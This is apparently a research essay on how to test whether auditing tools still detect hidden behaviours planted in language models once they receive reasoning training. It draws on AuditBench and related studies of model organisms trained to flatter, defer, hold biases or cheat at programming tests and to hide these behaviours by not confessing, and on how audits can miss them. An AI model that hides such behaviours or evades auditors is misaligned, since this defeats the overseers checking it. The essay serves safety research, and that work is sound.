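Venhoff and colleagues steered base models with learned directions and measured how much of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models this closed. Steering closed about 76% of the gap on average for Open-Reasoner-Zero, a family of models trained by reinforcement learning alone, compared with 11% for the DeepSeek-R1 distillations. The fairest comparison is at 32B, where both reasoning models started from Qwen2.5-32B. There, steering closed about 68% of the gap for the Open-Reasoner-Zero model and 20% for the distilled model, averaged over three problem sets. When Venhoff and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones in two of the reinforcement-learned pairs, the base model did worse than with no steering, so the choice of directions mattered.

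They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning behaviours it already has, while distillation adds new behaviours or changes existing ones. I think the claim about reinforcement learning is better supported than the one about distillation.

Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that a low score for the distilled models could also mean that the method failed to find the right directions. The steered base model had constant help from the reasoning model, so its success doesn't show that it could have reasoned this well by itself.

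Distillation does seem to add some new features to a model. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one shared list of features for two models, on three of the DeepSeek-R1 distillations and their base models. Most of the 32,768 features belonged to both models, but a small number belonged almost entirely to the distilled one, including features for doubting an earlier step and for verifying a calculation. A tool built on the base model would lack these features.

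The 14B distilled model seemed to have more features of its own than the 1.5B and 7B ones, which Baek and Tegmark interpret as a possible effect of size. But the base models could also explain the difference, because the two smaller models started from mathematics base models and the 14B one from a general base model. Baek and Tegmark also didn't apply the same procedure to a model trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show that only distillation creates such features.

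A simpler test is to track the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced it through the training of dozens of open models. Among base models that hardly ever wrote it, reinforcement learning introduced the word in 1 of 18 runs, and fine-tuning on reasoning traces introduced it in 13 of 14 models. Reinforcement learning still raised the score of Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32B model from 10.8% to 91.4% on a standard set of mathematics problems, though the model wrote "wait" only 4 times in nearly 2.4 million tokens. These results fit the account of rewards given above, although a model can reconsider a step without using any particular word.

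In Olmo 3, the word became common during midtraining, when its frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens. This is further evidence that the Olmo 3 base model is a poor choice for a control that has never seen reasoning traces.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't give models new reasoning ability comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Reinforcement-learned models beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. In one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

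In one comparison, Yue and colleagues tested the base, instruct, reinforcement-learned and distilled versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The distilled model solved considerably more problems than the base model at every number of attempts tested. They conclude that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns from the teacher, whereas reinforcement learning makes the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce.

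Many of the reinforcement-learned models that Yue and colleagues tested came from SimpleRL-Zoo, whose models had barely changed in Tsatsos's test, so their result may partly reflect weak training. Figures in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) support this possibility. On a hard 2025 competition, the 32B SimpleRL model solved 9.3% of problems within eight attempts, slightly less than its base model's 10%. Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained from the same base, solved 38.3%. Eight attempts are too few to settle the matter, and Yue and colleagues found that, given enough attempts, the base model also overtook DAPO, a much stronger 32B model. They leave open whether a longer training run would change the outcome.

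Zhang and colleagues' later experiment supports the idea that reinforcement learning narrows what a model writes. Their base model with borrowed tokens and their reinforcement-learned model performed nearly equally on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts the base model solved 67.5% of the problems and the reinforcement-learned model solved 61.4%. This narrowing matters to auditors because black-box methods often depend on drawing many varied responses, and a model with less variety may show a rare planted behaviour less often.

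### Are open runs strong enough to stand for frontier training?

Open reinforcement learning runs vary enormously in strength. Hu, Lu and colleagues compared three that started from Qwen2.5-32B, along with their own distillation of the same base:

| Model | Training problems | Solved in a 2024 competition | Average answer length there (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B base | None | 16.8% | 1,148 |
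| SimpleRL | 8,000 | 27.3% | 1,182 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 41.9% | 10,174 |
| DAPO | 17,000 | 50.6% | 7,916 |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 920 | 61.2% | 13,975 |

The numbers of problems aren't directly comparable, because reinforcement learning samples many answers to each problem and distillation supplies a complete worked trace. Answer length is a more useful measure, and by that measure SimpleRL is barely a reasoning model, because its answers are hardly longer than the base model's. Open-Reasoner-Zero or DAPO would be a much better choice for testing reinforcement learning at 32B.

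Olmo 3 has the best records of how much compute its reinforcement learning used. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, the DPO and RLVR stages of the 32B Think model used 96,561 GPU-hours, equal to about 9% of the 1.12 million used for everything before them. The RLVR stage trained on about 18.7 billion tokens, 33 times as many as the same stage for the 32B Instruct model. For Olmo 3.1 Think, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. If all the GPUs ran throughout, the extension took about 113,000 GPU-hours.

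Training with a lot of compute doesn't guarantee a large change in the model. Kou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on the 7B Think model, which had already been through SFT and DPO, raised its mathematics score only from 90% to 91% and its use of "wait" from 3.9 to 4.5 per thousand tokens. On RL-Zero, which started from the base model, the score rose from about 52% to 85% and the frequency of "wait" more than doubled. RL-Zero is therefore a stronger test of an audit tool. If the tool works equally well before and after the Think model's reinforcement learning, the most likely explanation may be that the model changed little.

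DeepSeek-R1-Zero is probably the closest open stand-in for frontier reinforcement learning. The 671B model trained for more than 8,000 steps, compared with 460 for the checkpoint Zhang and colleagues used, yet 86% of its weights were unchanged. This suggests that long runs don't necessarily change most of a model's weights, and in a smaller run Mukherjee and colleagues saw the unchanged share level off at around 80%. But *Sparsity Curse* (2026), which tracked a different model, reports that the changed share keeps growing as training goes on. Larger models in the same family also tend to have a smaller share of their weights changed, so the unchanged share might have been lower than 86% in a small model trained for as long.

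These runs do not establish how much a frontier company's training changes its models. Kou and colleagues say they did not test frontier-scale reinforcement learning, and nearly all the evidence here concerns mathematics. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* predicts that training on agent tasks and tool use will increase the tokens per attempt, potentially by orders of magnitude. Such training could also reward habits that never appear on mathematics problems, and some of these, such as working around a failed check, are relevant to audits.

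A null result is weak evidence that an auditing tool withstands reasoning training if the training barely changed the model. A white-box tool would almost certainly find a planted behaviour equally often in Qwen2.5-32B and in SimpleRL's version of it, because SimpleRL's training left the activations almost identical. The same result on Open-Reasoner-Zero would be stronger evidence, since that model's answers are about nine times as long as the base model's. A failure on SimpleRL's version would still be informative, because it would mean that a very small change is enough to break the tool.

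Researchers can make null results more useful by reporting how much training changed the model alongside the audit scores. They could start with the change in answer length and activation similarity, measured on both the prompt and the trace. Running the same audit on successive checkpoints of Olmo 3 RL-Zero would show whether the audit's success rate falls as training continues. If the rate stayed flat, that result would still apply only to the range of change tested.

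Distilled models may be better stand-ins for some frontier models than models trained with reinforcement learning alone, even though their training looks less similar. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B both combined SFT on reasoning traces with reinforcement learning. In Venhoff and colleagues' experiment, steering the base model closed only about 20% of the gap to QwQ-32B, roughly the same as for the distilled model of that size. One model is weak evidence, but it suggests that combining SFT with reinforcement learning can change a model more like distillation does than like reinforcement learning alone.

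## How can the effect of reasoning training be separated from the effect of size?

Separating the two effects requires four models: a small and a large instruct model, and a small and a large reasoning model. Researchers plant the same behaviour in all four, at as close to the same strength as possible, and run the same audit on each. The four models can all come from the Olmo 3 family, or they can be the 14B and 32B DeepSeek-R1 distillations and the Qwen2.5 instruct models of the same sizes.

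Let A(size, recipe) be the audit success rate on a model of that size and training recipe. Auditors usually validate their tools on small instruct models and want to use them on large reasoning models, so the transfer gap is A(small, instruct) − A(large, reasoning).

### Dividing the gap

Take these hypothetical success rates:

| | Instruct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 55% |
| Large | 60% | 30% |

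The gap is 70 − 30 = 40 percentage points. To divide it, change one thing at a time. If the recipe changes first, success falls from 70% to 55% (15 points for the recipe) and then from 55% to 30% (25 points for size). If size changes first, success falls from 70% to 60% (10 points for size) and then from 60% to 30% (30 points for the recipe). In symbols, the gap equals both of these sums:

- Recipe first: [A(small, instruct) − A(small, reasoning)] + [A(small, reasoning) − A(large, reasoning)]
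- Size first: [A(small, instruct) − A(large, instruct)] + [A(large, instruct) − A(large, reasoning)]

The recipe's share is therefore 15 or 30 points, depending on the order, and both orders are valid. They give different shares because reasoning training harms the audit more at the large size. Statisticians call this difference an interaction, and here it is 30 − 15 = 15 points. With no interaction, both orders would give the same shares.

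Economists and sociologists have long had this problem when they split a difference between two groups or two dates into parts. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, recommends keeping the interaction as a separate third part. That gives 15 points for the recipe, 10 for size and 15 for the two together. Naszodi compares the joint part to a cup of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water, so it would be arbitrary to credit the pleasure of drinking it to whichever was added second.

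| Figure for the recipe | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Effect at the small size | 15 | Success lost when a small model gets reasoning training |
| Effect at the large size | 30 | Success lost when a large model gets reasoning training |
| Average over both orders | 22.5 | The recipe's share if neither order has priority |
| Interaction | 15 | Extra damage from reasoning training at the large size |

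An auditor of frontier models cares most about the 30-point drop between the large models, but a team with a small budget can measure only the 15-point drop between the small ones. Suppose such a team audits the two small models, borrows somebody else's result for the large instruct model, and assumes no interaction between size and reasoning training. It would predict a success rate of 70 − 15 − 10 = 45% on the large reasoning model, but the true figure is 30%.

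The average of 22.5 is a Shapley value, which is each factor's contribution averaged over every possible order of adding the factors. It is a reasonable summary when the recipe effect has the same direction at both sizes, but it can mislead when the direction changes. Suppose the traces of small reasoning models reveal their motives and those of large ones conceal them. Reasoning training might then raise audit success from 50% to 60% at the small size and lower it from 50% to 30% at the large size. The average would be a loss of 5 points, which hides the gain at the small size and understates the loss at the large size.

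Such reversals occur in real data. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) compared death rates of men and women in intensive care. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the men's rate was 3.5 points higher. The patients' condition on admission accounted for 2.1 points of the gap when women were the reference group and −0.7 points when men were, although the negative figure could be due to chance. Quintero and colleagues advise analysts always to report both directions and object to averaging them when the signs differ.

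Audit researchers have one advantage over analysts of hospital data, because the small reasoning model and the large instruct model can both exist and researchers can audit them directly. Hospital analysts can't observe the same men with the women's measurements, so they have to estimate that figure with a statistical model.

In *ClickSight*, Radmehr, Tran and colleagues (2026) report a real case where the two orders differ, though on a different task. They had language models interpret logs of students' actions in two learning programs, and scored each interpretation from 0 to 1. Among Qwen3 models at three sizes, the thinking version scored higher than the instruct version by an average of 0.36 in a pharmacy simulation and 0.21 in a chemistry one. Moving from the 4B instruct model to the 80B one raised the score by only 0.14 and 0.08.

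In the pharmacy simulation, the 4B and 80B thinking models both scored 0.79, so increasing size after changing the training recipe adds nothing to the score. Increasing size first adds 0.14, but this isn't purely an effect of size because, as Radmehr and colleagues point out, the 80B model comes from a different generation of Qwen3 with different training.

Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose reasoning training divides the odds of a successful audit by three at both sizes. Success might fall from 75% (odds of 3 to 1) to 50% (1 to 1) at the small size, and from 25% (1 to 3) to 10% (1 to 9) at the large size. The drops are 25 and 15 percentage points, so there is an interaction in percentage points but not in odds. In the table of hypothetical success rates above, reasoning training divides the odds by 1.9 at the small size and by 3.5 at the large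 size, so the interaction appears on both scales. Researchers should check both scales before concluding that large models respond differently.

### Three kinds of comparison

The difference between the instruct and reasoning columns depends on which models fill them. Three kinds of comparison are available:

| Comparison | Held constant | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on or off in one model | All the weights | The effect of writing a trace |
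| Sibling checkpoints | Size and pretrained base | Everything that differs between two recipes |
| Successive stages of one model | All training up to that stage | The effect of adding the stage to what came before |

**Thinking on or off.** Comparing the same model with thinking on and off takes the fewest resources, since it needs only one planted model. Researchers could try it now, because Sheshadri and colleagues released a Qwen3 14B version of every AuditBench organism. They trained these versions on the same data as the Llama organisms, which don't write reasoning traces, so users should first check that the planted behaviour still appears with thinking on.

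Some models offer levels of reasoning effort instead of a switch that turns reasoning on or off. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such models at low and high effort. The models played a game with four buttons. One button turned up red 90% of the time, and the others did so half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the model had to name the biased button. High effort recovered 10.9 points of the accuracy that models lost by misreading their evidence, but only 3.0 points of the accuracy they lost by pressing uninformative buttons.

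Longer reasoning doesn't explain that pattern. One of the models spent 8,000 to 12,000 tokens choosing each button but only 2,000 to 5,000 on the final answer, where the benefit was greater. So if an audit result changes when thinking is switched on, the number of tokens may not be the reason. Low effort still involves some reasoning, so comparing effort levels probably shows less than switching reasoning off completely.

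A difference in audit success between sibling checkpoints can't be traced to one part of either model's training, as with the DeepSeek-R1 distillations and their instruct siblings. Models that share only a developer are even worse for comparison. In the *ClickSight* tests, GPT-5-nano, a small reasoning model, scored below GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode, but the two also differ in size and in the rest of their training.

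When two models come from successive training stages, the later one starts from the earlier one's weights, so any difference between them comes from the added stage. The effect of that stage still depends on the training before it. For example, reinforcement learning improved Olmo 3's mathematics far more when it started from the base model than when it followed SFT and DPO. Audit results could easily depend on earlier training in the same way.

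### A staged example

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) used both siblings and successive stages at two sizes, 14B and 32B. At each size, it compared Qwen2.5 Instruct, the DeepSeek-R1 distillation, and a model that another team had made by applying reinforcement learning to that distillation (DeepCoder at 14B and Skywork-OR1 at 32B).

Each model had to state its confidence in every answer. The calibration error is the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy across ten bands of confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each band. If 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right, those answers add nothing to the error.

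| Measure | Size | Instruct | Distilled | Distilled, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems solved | 14B | 11.3% | 46.7% | 57.7% |
| | 32B | 9.7% | 65.7% | 51.3% |
| Calibration error on those problems | 14B | 0.760 | 0.342 | 0.222 |
| | 32B | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| Calibration error on short factual questions | 14B | 0.625 | 0.719 | 0.705 |
| | 32B | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |
| Factual questions not attempted | 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
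| | 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |

The clearest change is in the last measure. The instruct models often declined to answer factual questions, the distilled models hardly ever did, and reinforcement learning made little further difference. An auditor would presumably get more answers from a reasoning model, but not better ones. Of the questions that only the distilled model attempted, it answered 2.4% correctly at 14B and 3.7% at 32B.

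Comparing the distilled Qwen models with the instruct models can't show that distillation removed the habit of saying "I don't know". Both were trained from the same base models, so the distilled models may never have had the habit. Zeng and colleagues therefore tested two reasoning models that were trained from instruct models. The count of "I don't know" answers fell from 2,492 to 43 for a 32B model and from 1,107 to 78 for the 70B Llama distillation. Training on reasoning traces therefore largely removed the habit in these two cases. Audit researchers can use the same check whenever a comparison of models with a shared base gives an interesting result.

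Reinforcement learning builds on the previous training stage at both sizes, but the training data differ. DeepCoder's developers trained the 14B model on code, and Skywork's trained the 32B model on mathematics. After reinforcement learning, the share of competition problems solved rose by 11 points at 14B and fell by 14 points at 32B, and there is no way to tell whether size or the different training explains this.

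The largest models in the study raise the same difficulty. On short factual questions, DeepSeek-R1 had a much lower calibration error than DeepSeek-V3 (0.324 against 0.515), whereas the 14B reasoning models did worse than their instruct counterpart. Zeng and colleagues suggest that larger models gain more from reasoning training. They may be right, but DeepSeek-R1 was also trained with a different recipe from the small models, including its own reinforcement learning. That difference alone could explain the apparent interaction between size and recipe.

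### Controls

A white-box tool can fail on a reasoning model because the information it relies on is gone or because the tool no longer fits the model. To tell these apart, researchers can run each tool on the reasoning model twice, once unchanged and once refitted. Suppose an audit with a linear probe succeeds in 50% of runs on the instruct model, but on the reasoning model it succeeds in only 20% with the same probe and 45% with a refitted one. Poor fit then accounts for 25 of the 30 points lost, and an auditor can recover those by refitting the probe. The other 5 points remain lost. The unchanged probe's score still matters because it shows what an auditor would get by reusing an old tool.

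AuditBench mixes the two approaches. Sheshadri and colleagues computed new steering vectors (directions added to the activations to change behaviour) for every organism, but reused an existing sparse autoencoder from the original Llama model. If somebody reran this code on a reasoning model, the steering tool would have an unfair advantage over the autoencoder, because only the steering vectors would be computed for the new model.

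Refitting should cover a tool's settings as well as its weights. Sheshadri and colleagues chose their filter thresholds by trial on 12 organisms, and thresholds that suit an instruct model may work poorly on a reasoning model. A fair comparison gives the tool the same amount of tuning for each model, using behaviours that are not in the final test.

Black-box tools such as prefilling also need adapting. Prefilling forces a reply to begin with words the auditor has chosen. In a reasoning model, those words could go at the start of the reasoning trace or the start of the answer, and researchers should try both.

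Wang and colleagues trained model organisms to have biases in medical reasoning, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and asked them to think step by step. The more often an organism openly used its bias in that reasoning, the better a black-box auditor did, with a correlation of 0.79. Much of an auditor's success on a reasoning model could therefore come from being able to read the trace.

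Three conditions separate the effect of the model's thinking from the effect of the auditor reading the trace: thinking off, thinking on with the trace hidden from the auditor, and thinking on with the trace visible. Suppose the audit success rates are 50%, 40% and 60%, respectively. Thinking then lowers the success rate by 10 points, and reading the trace raises it by 20. A researcher who skipped the hidden condition would see only the net gain of 10 points.

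Both models need enough tokens to finish their replies. AuditBench's best tools send the model up to 100 prompts at once and cut each reply off at 128 tokens. Its steering tool cuts replies off at 100 tokens. A reasoning model would usually still be thinking at that point, so the auditor would see the beginnings of up to 100 reasoning traces and no answers. The tool would appear to fail because of reasoning training when the real cause was the token limit.

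Raising the limit would give the agent far more to read. If each trace ran to 2,000 tokens, 100 replies would come to 200,000 tokens, compared with at most 12,800 from the instruct model. The investigation would be no shorter, because AuditBench stops its agent after the agent has written 25,000 tokens and doesn't count what the tools return. Researchers can equalise the number of replies, which gives the auditor the same number of chances, or the total tokens, which gives it the same amount to read. The two choices could well produce different transfer gaps, so both are worth reporting.

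The most informative behaviours are those the agent finds in a middling share of runs on the small instruct model, because their scores have room to move. With chat alone, AuditBench's agent identified an organism's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, and a habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. A behaviour that the agent almost always finds can hide a modest loss, since an audit may become harder without failing, and one that it almost never finds can't show a loss.

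Researchers should pick these behaviours from separate pilot runs. If they use the same runs to choose behaviours and to measure success, some behaviours will qualify by luck. The scores for those behaviours will tend to move back toward their average when the audit is run on another model, which can look like a transfer gap.

The floor may also be above zero. AuditBench's agent submits ten guesses, and a run counts as a success if any of them is right. An agent that always includes flattery in its list will report flattery even in a model that has no hidden behaviour. Running the audit on the unmodified versions of the four models would show how often this happens.

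The models won't be equally capable, as the competition scores in Zeng and colleagues' study show, and capability can affect an audit in either direction. Among Wang and colleagues' race-bias model organisms, a white-box tool that translates activations into words detected more of the bias in those with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among the gender-bias organisms, it detected less in those with better general chat ability (−0.40).

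Reasoning training makes models more capable, which complicates any attempt to adjust the results statistically for capability. If a reasoning model hides its behaviour better because it is more capable, the adjustment removes part of the effect that the researcher set out to measure. The unadjusted figure is the right one for an auditor who has to audit the model as it is. The adjusted figure is useful for the narrower question of whether reasoning training makes audits harder in some way that a general gain in ability would not.

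### Counting behaviours instead of runs

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in four ways each and ran the agent 16 times on every organism, for a total of 896 runs per tool. Extra runs on one organism make the result for that organism more precise, but they don't help estimate how the audit would do on a behaviour outside the 14. An auditor of a real model always faces a behaviour that wasn't in the test set.

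Results differ greatly between behaviours. When the AuditBench agent received summaries from Petri, an automated tool that holds test conversations with a model, the agent's overall success rate fell slightly, from 35.5% to 30.9%. Its successes rose from 17 to 41 of 64 runs on deference to users but fell from 60 to 37 on animal welfare, so a different choice of behaviours could easily have made Petri appear helpful overall.

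Suppose researchers plant each of 14 behaviours in a separate copy of a small instruct model and a separate copy of a small reasoning model, then audit each copy 16 times. On average, the success rate is 15 percentage points lower on the reasoning model. The true drop varies between behaviours with a standard deviation of 20 points. The result of a single audit has a standard deviation of about 50 points, because the audit either succeeds or fails.

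- If the researchers treat all 224 runs per model as independent, the standard error is 4.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 24 points. The loss looks well established.
- If they take the difference for each behaviour and treat the 14 differences as the data, the standard error is 7.1 points. The interval runs from just below 0 to about 30, so the loss could be nothing.

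Doubling the number of behaviours would reduce the correct standard error to 5.0 points, compared with 5.6 for ten times as many runs, and would need only a fifth as many audits. The interaction is harder to measure because it is a difference between two differences. If it also varies by 20 points between behaviours, detecting a 15-point interaction four times out of five would take nearly 40 behaviours, almost three times as many as AuditBench has.

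Large collections of organisms can hide this weakness. Wang and colleagues audited 163 medical organisms, but there were only three biases among them. The auditor did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias. All three white-box tools improved its results on race, but one worsened its results on age. For predicting results on a fourth bias, the sample size is closer to three than to 163.

A regression can put all of this into one analysis. In its simplest form:

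log-odds of success = b₀ + b₁ × recipe + b₂ × size + b₃ × (recipe × size) + u

Recipe is 0 for an instruct model and 1 for a reasoning model. Size is the number of doublings above the smallest model. The last term, u, is a random effect that allows each behaviour to be easier or harder to find than average in every model.

Suppose the small and large models in the original example have 8B and 64B parameters, three doublings apart. Ignoring u, the four success rates give b₀ = 0.85, b₁ = −0.65, b₂ = −0.15 and b₃ = −0.20. Reasoning training lowers the log-odds of success by 0.65 at 8B, and by a further 0.20 with each doubling in size.

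The coefficient b₁ is the effect of reasoning training only where the size variable equals zero, which here means at 8B. If the researcher measured size from 64B instead, the same data would give b₁ = −1.25. Choosing the zero point for size is therefore the same as choosing between 15 points and 30.

A single random effect allows some behaviours to be harder to find than others, but it assumes that reasoning training hurts the audit equally for all of them. This makes the estimate look more precise than it is, as does counting runs as if they were independent. The model should therefore also let the effect of reasoning training vary by behaviour. It should include a random effect for each organism too, because runs on the same organism resemble one another.

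With only two sizes, researchers can't tell whether the effect changes steadily with each doubling, so extrapolating from 64B to a frontier model would be a guess. A study of one family also covers only one reasoning-training recipe, however many behaviours researchers plant. Its confidence interval applies to new behaviours in those four models, and generalising to reasoning training as a whole requires several families.

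### Why shares of variance can mislead

Another approach is to compare many existing models and estimate how much of the variation in their results comes from training and how much from size. Guiomar and colleagues did this for 19 open models in the button game. They grouped the models by three types of training and calculated R², the share of variation that a regression accounts for. R² was 0.862 for type of training alone, 0.088 for size alone, and 0.889 for the two together. They conclude that training matters much more than size.

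The order in which variables enter the regression matters little for size, which accounts for 0.088 of the variance if entered first and 0.027 if entered second. Order matters a lot for architecture, because whether a model is a mixture-of-experts overlaps with its type of training in this sample. Architecture accounts for 0.416 of the variance by itself but adds only 0.044 after type of training is included.

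The result is suggestive for audits, but Guiomar and colleagues defined their types of training partly by how the models were allowed to respond. "Base" models had to answer in a single token, "chain-of-thought" models could write up to 500, and "reasoning" models either had an adjustable level of effort or produced long traces of their own. Some of the 0.862 may therefore come from being allowed to write before answering. An on-or-off comparison would separate that effect from the effect of training.

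Shares of variance also depend on which models are in the sample, even when the effects themselves stay the same. Suppose reasoning training always lowers audit success by 20 points and each doubling of size lowers it by 2, with no interaction. In a sample split evenly between the two recipes and between 8B and 16B models, the recipe accounts for 99% of the variance that the two factors explain. If 512B models replace the 16B ones, size accounts for 26%. If, in addition, only one model in ten is a reasoning model, each factor accounts for half.

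Open models with well-documented recipes cover a narrow range of sizes. The two Olmo 3 sizes are only about two doublings apart, so a study of that family would probably attribute only a small share of the variation in audit results to size, even if audits became far harder at frontier scale. A difference in percentage points between two named models avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which other models are in the study.

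## How can the same hidden behaviour be planted in every model of a family?

Comparing an instruct model with a reasoning model requires the same hidden behaviour in both, at about the same strength. If the instruct model flatters users in 80% of its replies and the reasoning model does so in 40%, an auditor will probably catch the instruct model more often even if reasoning training has no effect on audits. The training that plants a behaviour also affects how easy the behaviour is to find, so matching its strength isn't enough.

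### How much planting matters in AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of AuditBench's 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in two ways. Some organisms learned from 6,000 chat transcripts, half demonstrating the behaviour and half ordinary. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents in which researchers test a fictional AI called PRISM-4 and observe the behaviour. During the audit, a system prompt tells the organism that it is PRISM-4.

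The organisms often confessed to their hidden behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. The milder version of this training has the organism imitate replies with the confession edited out, and the stronger version also penalises confessing. Combining each of the 14 behaviours with two planting methods and two versions of this training gives 56 organisms.

The auditing agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, which makes ten guesses at the end of each investigation. Its success rate depended heavily on its tools:

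| What the agent had in addition to chat | Runs in which a guess was right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion makes the organism continue a piece of raw text, outside any conversation.

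The planting method affected the agent's success rate about as much as the choice of tools did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group (documents, milder training against confession) and 22.2% on the hardest (transcripts, stronger training), a gap of 29 points with the same base model and the same 14 behaviours. A researcher who used documents for the instruct model and transcripts for the reasoning model could therefore find a gap of that size between the two models from the planting alone.

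How a behaviour is planted can also determine whether a tool helps or hurts an audit. White-box tools raised the agent's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average in the easiest group, but lowered it by nearly 4 points on organisms with the stronger training against confession. Text completion with a helper scored above 80% on both groups of document-trained organisms, which implies only about 31% on the transcript-trained ones. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* similarly reports that a tool that compares a fine-tuned model's weights with the original's greatly improved results on document-trained organisms but barely helped on the others.

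Document-trained organisms are probably easier to audit partly because they repeat their training documents. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) examined 18,584 completions from document-trained AuditBench organisms, without the PRISM-4 system prompt, and 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of these leaks, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those described the hidden behaviour as fact. If the sample is typical, about 3 in 100 completions reveal the behaviour unprompted. A real model with a hidden behaviour is unlikely to have been trained on 40,000 documents about it, so a tool that relies on such leaks may be useless outside the test set. In a matched family, comparing document-trained organisms might mostly measure whether reasoning training makes a model leak less.

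An audit score also depends on how well the agent uses its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. On an organism that cheats at programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. To develop tools faster and more cheaply, Sheshadri and colleagues also scored most of them without the agent, by giving a fixed set of each tool's outputs to a model that guessed the behaviour from those alone. Doing the same across a matched family would help show whether a tool no longer reveals the relevant information on the reasoning model or the agent fails to use it.

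### The Qwen3 14B versions

AuditBench's Qwen3 14B versions showed the behaviours and rarely confessed, but the published audit scores come from the Llama organisms. The Qwen model is a fifth of the size of the Llama model, was pretrained by Alibaba rather than Meta, and was post-trained with a two-phase distillation that gave it a thinking mode. If audits of the Qwen set had a lower success rate than the published ones, any of these differences could be the cause.

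The Qwen versions are also poor examples of reasoning models. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, the version that defers to users opened and closed its reasoning correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100% before the behaviour was planted. Some traces began with junk, such as the Chinese word for "law enforcement". When the testers forced a reasoning block, the model still seemed able to use it.

One of AuditBench's developers replied that the team had deliberately trained these versions without reasoning, using a chat format with no thinking tags, which probably explains the damage. The developer added that training organisms not to reveal their secrets is harder when they can think. Comparing these versions with thinking on and off would therefore partly measure their broken reasoning. Researchers who want that comparison should plant the behaviours again, using examples that contain reasoning.

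### Equal strength, unequal difficulty

AuditBench's organisms vary in how strongly they show their behaviours, which could explain some of the 29-point gap. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) removed most of this variation in strength. They planted three harmless behaviours in two small models, Olmo 2 1B and Google's Gemma 3 1B, using seven training methods. Six of these trained a finished model further on transcripts, documents or DPO pairs, each with and without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh, "integrated" DPO, built the behaviour into the data for Olmo's original DPO stage, so the model learned it during ordinary post-training.

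For each organism they measured an expression rate, the share of replies that show the behaviour on 435 prompts that ought to trigger it. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the methods roughly agreed. For Olmo, the results were:

| Behaviour | Rate before planting | Range across methods |
|---|---|---|
| False facts about baking cakes | 3.2% | 23.4% to 30.6% |
| A preference for Italian food | 3.0% | 9.2% to 14.5% |
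| Submarines in military topics | 20.7% | 74.9% to 80.5% |

The last row leaves out the two document-trained organisms, which Szablewski and colleagues excluded because their behaviour was too easy to guess from ordinary outputs.

Large differences remained. One white-box tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right behaviour being identified 41.1% of the time on average for the trained organisms, but only 10.8% for those made with integrated DPO. Retraining the cake organisms with the data in a different order changed little, so chance in training probably doesn't explain most of the differences.

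They also made "students" by training a clean model on transcripts written by an organism of the other architecture. At matched strength, the oracle's average fell to 16.3%, and to 5.6% when the original organism had learned its behaviour through DPO. This matters for distilled-reasoning models because the obvious way to plant a behaviour in one is to put it in the teacher's traces. If the instruct model learns the same behaviour from documents, the distilled model may be harder to read simply because it learned from another model's outputs.

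Using one planting method for the whole family reduces this problem but does not remove it. The ranking of methods changed between behaviours and sometimes between Olmo and Gemma, so a method that leaves clear traces in an instruct model could leave fainter ones in the reasoning model from the same family. The best protection is to plant each behaviour in at least two ways and check that the transfer gap has the same sign under each. These results come from two 1B models with harmless habits, neither of them a reasoning model, so they are limited evidence about larger models or reasoning models, but nothing in them suggests that the problem goes away.

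### How to match the strength

The number of test prompts limits how closely two organisms can be matched for strength. AuditBench measures strength on 50 scenarios per organism. If two organisms both score 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference between them runs from about −20 to +20 points. With 435 prompts, it narrows to about 7 points either way. Rare behaviours need a tighter match in percentage points, because an organism that shows its preference 14.5% of the time does so more than 1.5 times as often as one that shows it 9.2% of the time.

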